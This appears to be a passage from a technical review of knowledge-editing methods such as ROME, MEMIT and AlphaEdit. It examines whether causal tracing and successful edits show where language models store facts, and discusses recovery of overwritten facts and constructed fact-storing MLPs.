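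UltraEdit's 83.5% after 2 million edits is harder to compare because none of these stricter tests included UltraEdit. Scores for unedited models suggest that its usual tests are much more lenient. Unedited Llama-3 scored 36.8% when Ma and colleagues tested UltraEdit on zsRE, but an unedited, instruction-trained version scored only 2.8% when Li and colleagues used free generation and a judge. Partial credit for single tokens is a likely cause of the gap, though the two groups may also have used different prompts and questions.

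UltraEdit's normalization may well prevent the collapse that Yang and colleagues found in ROME and MEMIT. But the edited model could well write far fewer than 83.5% of the new answers correctly when it isn't given the earlier words of each answer.

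## Does a successful edit show where the fact was stored?

The inference behind ROME, that middle-layer MLPs store facts, is based on two findings. In causal tracing, these MLPs have the strongest effects at the last subject token. Editing one of them changes the model's answer, even when the prompt is reworded, and leaves most answers about similar subjects unchanged.

If an edit would work anywhere in the model, its success where tracing found strong effects is weak evidence that the fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues therefore ran ROME in GPT-2 XL at every combination of layer and token, using the chosen token to supply the key. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalization and specificity peaked in the middle layers. At earlier or later tokens, the edits generalized poorly, changed answers about other subjects, or both. Generalization was highest at layer 18,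 inside the region that tracing had identified. They concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

This sweep is the best support for the inference, because the edits could have worked equally well at every layer but didn't. However, it compares two averages across facts. Suppose tracing effects peak at layer 10 for half the facts and at layer 20 for the other half, while edits work best at layer 15 for all of them. Both averages would be centred on layer 15, yet tracing a particular fact would not help anyone choose which layer to edit.

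The sweep is also in tension with Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. If that is true, an edit at layer 18 should succeed whether training stored the original fact there or in layer 12.

### One fact at a time

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the results of tracing and editing for each fact. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that each case had some knowledge to locate. They then traced the MLPs, restoring five layers at a time.

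For many facts, the effect was strongest outside layers 4 to 9, the range given for ROME and MEMIT edits. Layers are numbered from 1 here, so these seem to be layers 3 to 8 in the MEMIT paper. Some facts peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The exact position of a peak depends partly on window size. With a window of ten, the value for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, which gives layer 5 an advantage.

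Hase and colleagues edited every fact with ROME at nine different layers, from the first to the last. They measured success by how far the new answer's probability rose as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P'[o^*] - P[o^*]}{1 - P[o^*]}$$

Here $P$ is the probability before the edit and $P'$ is the probability after. If an edit raises the probability of the new answer from 2% to 51%, the score is 0.5. The tracing effect is scaled similarly, as the share of the lost probability that restoring the layers brings back.

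When ROME was used to edit GPT-J, its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. If a successful edit showed where a fact was stored, these scores would imply that GPT-J stores the typical fact in each of layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25.

Edits also didn't work better where tracing had found a stronger effect. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues used linear regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores layer choice and tracing effect each explained. Layer choice alone accounted for 94.7%, and tracing effect alone for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

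In the last layer, ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject, but no later attention layer can carry the change to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. An edit there can hardly succeed, whatever the layer stores. The averages at the other eight layers all lie between 96% and 100%, so most of the 94.7% of variation explained by "layer" must come from the gap between the last layer and the rest. This makes the figure less informative than it looks, and it left only about 5% of the variation for tracing to explain.

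The scores for rephrased prompts are a fairer test because they vary much more. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of that variation, and tracing added only 2.4 points, leaving about 70% unexplained. For neighbouring subjects, tracing added 0.5 points.

GPT-J might spread each fact over so many layers that every edit reaches some part of it. To check this, Hase and colleagues repeated the test on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects. For each of these, at most three other layers had at least half the effect of the strongest one. Tracing still added only 0.2 points. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, for a tracing window of ten layers, and for tracing effects taken only at the last subject token. It also held when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

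### Making the edit resemble the trace

Causal tracing recovers a true answer from a damaged prompt, whereas ROME inserts a false answer using an intact one. Perhaps this mismatch explains why the two are unrelated. To find out, Hase and colleagues designed four other editing tasks. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", these were:

- Tracing Reversal, which makes the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject.
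- Fact Erasure, which lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification, which raises the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Forcing, which makes the model answer "Spain" even though noise hides the subject, as in causal tracing.

The table shows the share of variation in rewrite scores that the choice of layer explained, and how many percentage points the tracing results added. It covers ROME and a form of fine-tuning restricted to five adjacent layers, the same number that tracing restored.

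| Task | ROME, layer alone | Added by tracing | Fine-tuning, layer alone | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false fact | 94.7% | 0.1 | 77.5% | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | 29.4% | 1.5 | 75.1% | 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7% | 0.0 | 69.8% | 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0% | 0.0 | 42.4% | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2% | 0.3 | 63.4% | 3.2 |

Fact Erasure is the most surprising case because removing a fact seems to require knowing where it is stored. But the task only tests whether the answer changes, and an edit can lower the probability of "Spain" by making another word more likely, without removing the stored fact.

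Tracing helped most in Fact Forcing, where it added about 3 points for both forms of fine-tuning Hase and colleagues tried. The noisy input seems to be the reason, because changing the target answer or lowering its probability made little difference in the other tasks. Even in Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

These results refute the idea that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit. They don't settle whether MLPs store facts, and they don't contradict the finding that the last subject token is important for recall. Hase and colleagues accept that finding, partly because ROME works best at this token on average, though they note that testing each fact individually would give stronger evidence.

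It is also unclear whether tracing or editing fails to show where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues often describe the tracing peak as the place where a fact is stored, and conclude that edits succeed elsewhere. But tracing measures activations, not weights, so the fact may not be stored at the peak. Either way, the tracing and editing results no longer support each other.

The experiments tested two models of up to 6 billion parameters on short English prompts, and all the edits changed MLPs. Hase and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently.

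### Tests on newer models

Two studies from 2026 re-examine the link between tracing and editing. *KnowledgeDebugger* presents a tool for exploring how models recall facts and traces three phrasings of one fact about the Eiffel Tower. The strongest layer was 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in".

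The weights are the same for all three prompts, so the fact's location in them can't have changed. Some of the difference must come from how the model processes each sentence. The third prompt could just as well continue with "France" or "the world" as with a city. This is only one fact, but it illustrates a practical problem for ROME, which has to edit a single layer.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared average tracing effects with average editing success across groups of four layers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures rank the groups in the same order, was 0.98 in the model LLaDA but only 0.33 in the model Dream. In Dream, tracing effects declined after the early-to-middle layers, but edits still worked in many later layers.

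Two other ways of locating facts, one based on gradients and one on disabling MLPs, had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with causal tracing in both models. The poor match in Dream is therefore not specific to causal tracing. Like the evidence from ROME's original sweep, the close match in LLaDA comes from comparing averages over many facts, so it doesn't show that tracing could pick the best layer for an individual fact.

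### What a rank-one edit needs in order to work

ROME's formula helps explain why edits succeed in so many places. Suppose adding a certain vector to the hidden state at "Space Needle" makes the model answer "Paris". ROME can make any layer that receives the subject's key output this vector, whatever its weight matrix $W$ contains, because the update uses $W$ only to calculate the difference between the required output and the current one.

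If training had left $W_{out}$ in one middle layer filled with zeros, and the rest of the model had learned to work without it, that layer would store nothing. But $W_{in}$ would still produce different keys for different subjects, so ROME could write the new location into $W_{out}$. The edit could generalize to reworded prompts, because words after the subject don't affect the key. It could also be specific, as long as other landmarks had sufficiently different keys.

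An edit succeeds only if the layer's input identifies the subject and later layers respond to the added vector. The middle layers at the last subject token meet both requirements. At earlier and later tokens, many unrelated prompts produce similar inputs, or keys. By the highest layers, attention has already collected most of the relevant information from the subject, so a change there comes too late.

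ROME's sweep could thus have produced the same pattern even if the middle MLPs had stored nothing about the Space Needle. The sweep is weak evidence of which matrix held the original fact, but it is good evidence of how information about the subject reaches the answer, and it agrees with the steps that Geva and colleagues found by blocking attention.

### Does the new fact override the old one?

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit can have this effect because each layer adds its output to the hidden state. Suppose that five layers each contribute 1 unit towards "Seattle". An edit in another layer that contributes 8 units towards "Paris" outweighs their total of 5, even though all five original contributions are still there.

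They also find this surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. They cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues as showing that arbitrarily swapping layers greatly damages a model. Meng and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study for the claim that changing the order of layers makes little difference. Both descriptions could be accurate if small changes to the order are mostly harmless and large ones are not.

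Earlier results support the idea of overriding. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single MLP in causal tracing, the effect was generally negligible, so one MLP normally contributes little to the answer. An edit to that MLP must therefore do more than replace its usual contribution. ROME also makes the new answer far more probable than the model's answers for ordinary facts, which is expected if the edit has to outweigh other layers.

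Edits in early layers may work differently, because later MLPs receive the edited hidden state as input. The edit can therefore change which facts those MLPs add instead of competing with those facts. To measure damage to a subject's other properties, Hase and colleagues generated five short texts from prompts such as "Space Needle is a" before each edit, then measured how much the edit lowered the model's probability of producing them. Edits in later layers generally did less damage. We would expect this if early edits change what all the following layers do with the subject, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

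If an edit only overrides a fact, removing the edit should bring the old answer back. Anyone who has the original weights can remove the edit by subtraction. Youssef and colleagues did so without them, by removing the largest components of the edited matrix. The table shows the best results for single ROME edits, as percentages of 310 cases.

| Model | Components removed | Original next token | New answer remains |
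|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 10 | 62.9 | 27.4 |

GPT-J produced neither the original token nor the inserted answer in about 18% of cases. Some such outputs were close to the original. For example, GPT-2 XL called David Beckham a "footballer" instead of a "soccer player". The model's probabilities for all possible next tokens also moved back towards their original values, and in GPT-J their average divergence from those values fell from 11.6 to 0.2.

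The procedure gives the model no information about the old answer, so the model must still have contained it after the edit. This is good evidence that ROME hides old facts without erasing them, but it doesn't show where they are stored. ROME adds its update to $W$, so the original $W$ is still part of the sum, and the other layers haven't changed. The old answer could come from the edited matrix, from other layers, or from both. To find out which, researchers would also have to remove the original matrix's contribution and test whether the old answer remains.

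The original answers can often be recovered after mass edits too. After MEMIT wrote 1,000 facts in one batch, Youssef and colleagues recovered the original next token in 59% of cases in GPT-J, 67% in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and 47% in Qwen2.5. For single AlphaEdit edits, they recovered it in 81% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 64% in Llama 3, but only after removing 475 and 2,162 components, respectively, from each edited matrix. If someone edits a model to delete private information, a changed answer therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

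### Finding the new fact in the weights

We know where an inserted fact is because the edit put it there. Youssef and colleagues tested whether they could recover such a fact from the weights without knowing what the edit was about. Their method, EditScope, inserts an edited matrix into the network and gives the model five meaningless tokens in place of a prompt. They trained other weights in one layer on 600 edited matrices until the model output the object each edit had inserted.

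On edits not in its training set, EditScope identified the right object in 99.4% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 97.6% for GPT-J, 96.5% for Llama 3 and 91.2% for Qwen2.5. It was almost as accurate for relations missing from that set. In a separate test on GPT-2 XL, a simple classifier was 64.9% accurate at identifying which of 30 relations an edit concerned, compared with 3.6% for guessing.

This is more direct evidence of location than a changed answer, because the information comes from the matrix itself. Similar evidence for facts that a model learned in training would show where they are stored much more convincingly than editing does. Geva and colleagues took a step toward this by reading links between subjects and answers from the weights of attention heads.

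Failing to read a fact from a matrix doesn't show that the fact is absent. EditScope identified only 1.9% of AlphaEdit's insertions in GPT-2 XL and 2.8% in Llama 3, although Youssef and colleagues tested only successful edits. They attribute EditScope's better results on ROME's edits to how strongly ROME writes a fact, which makes the new object more prominent in the matrix than AlphaEdit does. Facts from ordinary training are probably less prominent than ROME's too, so they may be as hard to find this way as AlphaEdit's.

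### How many facts an MLP can hold

Another approach is to ask whether MLPs could hold all of a model's facts. A fact with $V$ possible answers takes about $\log_2 V$ bits to specify, or roughly 20 bits for a million answers. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters needed to store $F$ facts grows at least in proportion to $F \log V$.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, cite several studies, including work by Allen-Zhu and Li from 2024, which found that trained language models store facts at the best possible rate. These studies measured how much the whole model can store, not how much of that storage is in the MLPs and how much is in attention.

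To study MLPs on their own, Dugan and colleagues represent each fact as a link between a key vector and one of a list of answer vectors. An MLP $g$ stores the fact if its output for the key matches the right answer better than any other:

$$g(k_i)\cdot v_{f(i)} > g(k_i)\cdot v_j \quad \text{for every other answer } j$$

The simplest way for an MLP to store facts is to use a separate neuron for each one. A neuron needs one parameter for each component of its vectors, so with 1,000 components, each fact needs at least 1,000 parameters. The most efficient storage possible would need closer to 20, up to a constant factor. An MLP that stores facts efficiently therefore has to share its neurons among many facts, which is another reason to doubt that a few neurons hold each fact.

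The construction by Dugan and colleagues turns each key into a short code, then expands the code into an output vector. The codes can be short because a random projection to a few dimensions usually preserves which answer matches best. If the answer vectors are well spread out, the number of parameters grows in proportion to $F \log V$, the best possible rate. The construction needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier one. MLPs trained in the ordinary way needed about 20 times fewer still, so they may store facts quite differently.

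### Every MLP can be described as a memory

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler construction that is close to Kohonen's memory from 1972. Two random matrices, $A$ and $G$, transform each key, and the output matrix is a sum of one product per fact:

$$g(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_{f(i)}\,(Ak_i \odot Gk_i)^T$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors component by component.

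As in Kohonen's memory, each fact is spread over nearly the whole matrix and interferes with the others. Garcia and colleagues measure the margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds that of its closest rival. For randomly spread vectors with $d$ components and an MLP with $m$ neurons, the smallest margin over all $F$ facts satisfies

$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - c\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

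where $c$ is a constant. The second term is the crosstalk. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 facts makes $F \log F$ about 2.15 times as large, so the MLP needs about 2.15 times as many parameters to keep the same guaranteed margin. A margin just above zero is enough to store a fact, but attention passes on a slightly noisy version of the key. In their experiments, transformers could use the stored facts reliably only when the margin was well above zero.

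Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP can be rewritten as a memory of this kind. Write the MLP as $g(x) = B\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector that enters the output matrix. Choose any $F$ inputs $x_i$ and let

$$\Sigma = \frac1F\sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^T$$

If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, then

$$\frac1F\sum_i g(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = B\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = g(z)$$

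for every input $z$. The left side is a memory that stores the MLP's own outputs for the chosen inputs. The proof requires only that the inputs vary enough, so it holds for an MLP with random weights and for inputs that have nothing to do with facts. Describing an MLP as a key-value memory is always possible, which makes it a useful way to calculate edits but no evidence that a particular MLP stores facts.

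Constructed memories can also work differently from the one that ROME assumes. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, built an MLP that can supply any missing part of a triple. For example, it returns the answer when given the subject and relation, and the subject when given the relation and answer. It reserves three neurons for each pair of subject and answer, one for each missing part, so recall in the reverse direction uses its own weights. Its key for finding an answer is the sum of the subject and relation vectors, whereas ROME's key represents only the subject.

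### Editing a model whose facts are in the MLP

Constructed MLPs let researchers test editing in a model where the location of the facts is known. Dugan and colleagues placed a fact-storing MLP in a one-layer transformer, kept the MLP fixed, and trained the rest of the network to use it. They then replaced it with an MLP that stored different facts. Without further training, the transformer gave more than 99% of the new answers.

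Replacing the whole MLP is stronger evidence of where the facts were stored than a ROME edit is. ROME adds to a matrix and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the old fact could survive anywhere. Replacing the MLP removes everything the old one stored. If the attention weights had stored the old facts, the model would have kept giving at least some of the old answers.

This result required a rather artificial model. To make the transformer rely on the MLP, Dugan and colleagues removed the residual connections, which normally carry information past it, and fixed part of the attention layer. In another experiment, they trained one-layer transformers on artificial sentences about books and their authors. Replacing the MLP again changed more than 99% of the facts as intended, and raised the loss on other words by less than about 3%.

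They compared this method with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on the same task, scoring each by the geometric mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity. When a tenth of the facts changed, replacing the MLP scored about twice as high as the other methods. Garcia and colleagues report a nearly perfect score for replacing the MLP with one of their own, and scores as low as about 30% for earlier methods.

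Replacement has a large advantage in this comparison because the new MLP is built from a complete list of facts, including those that should stay the same. ROME and MEMIT have only the key covariance to represent what the model already knows.

The low scores of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit matter more for the question of location, because these methods changed the MLP that held the facts in these small transformers and still did badly. In GPT-J, ROME succeeded at nearly every layer, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Whether an edit succeeds is therefore not a reliable guide to where the fact was stored.
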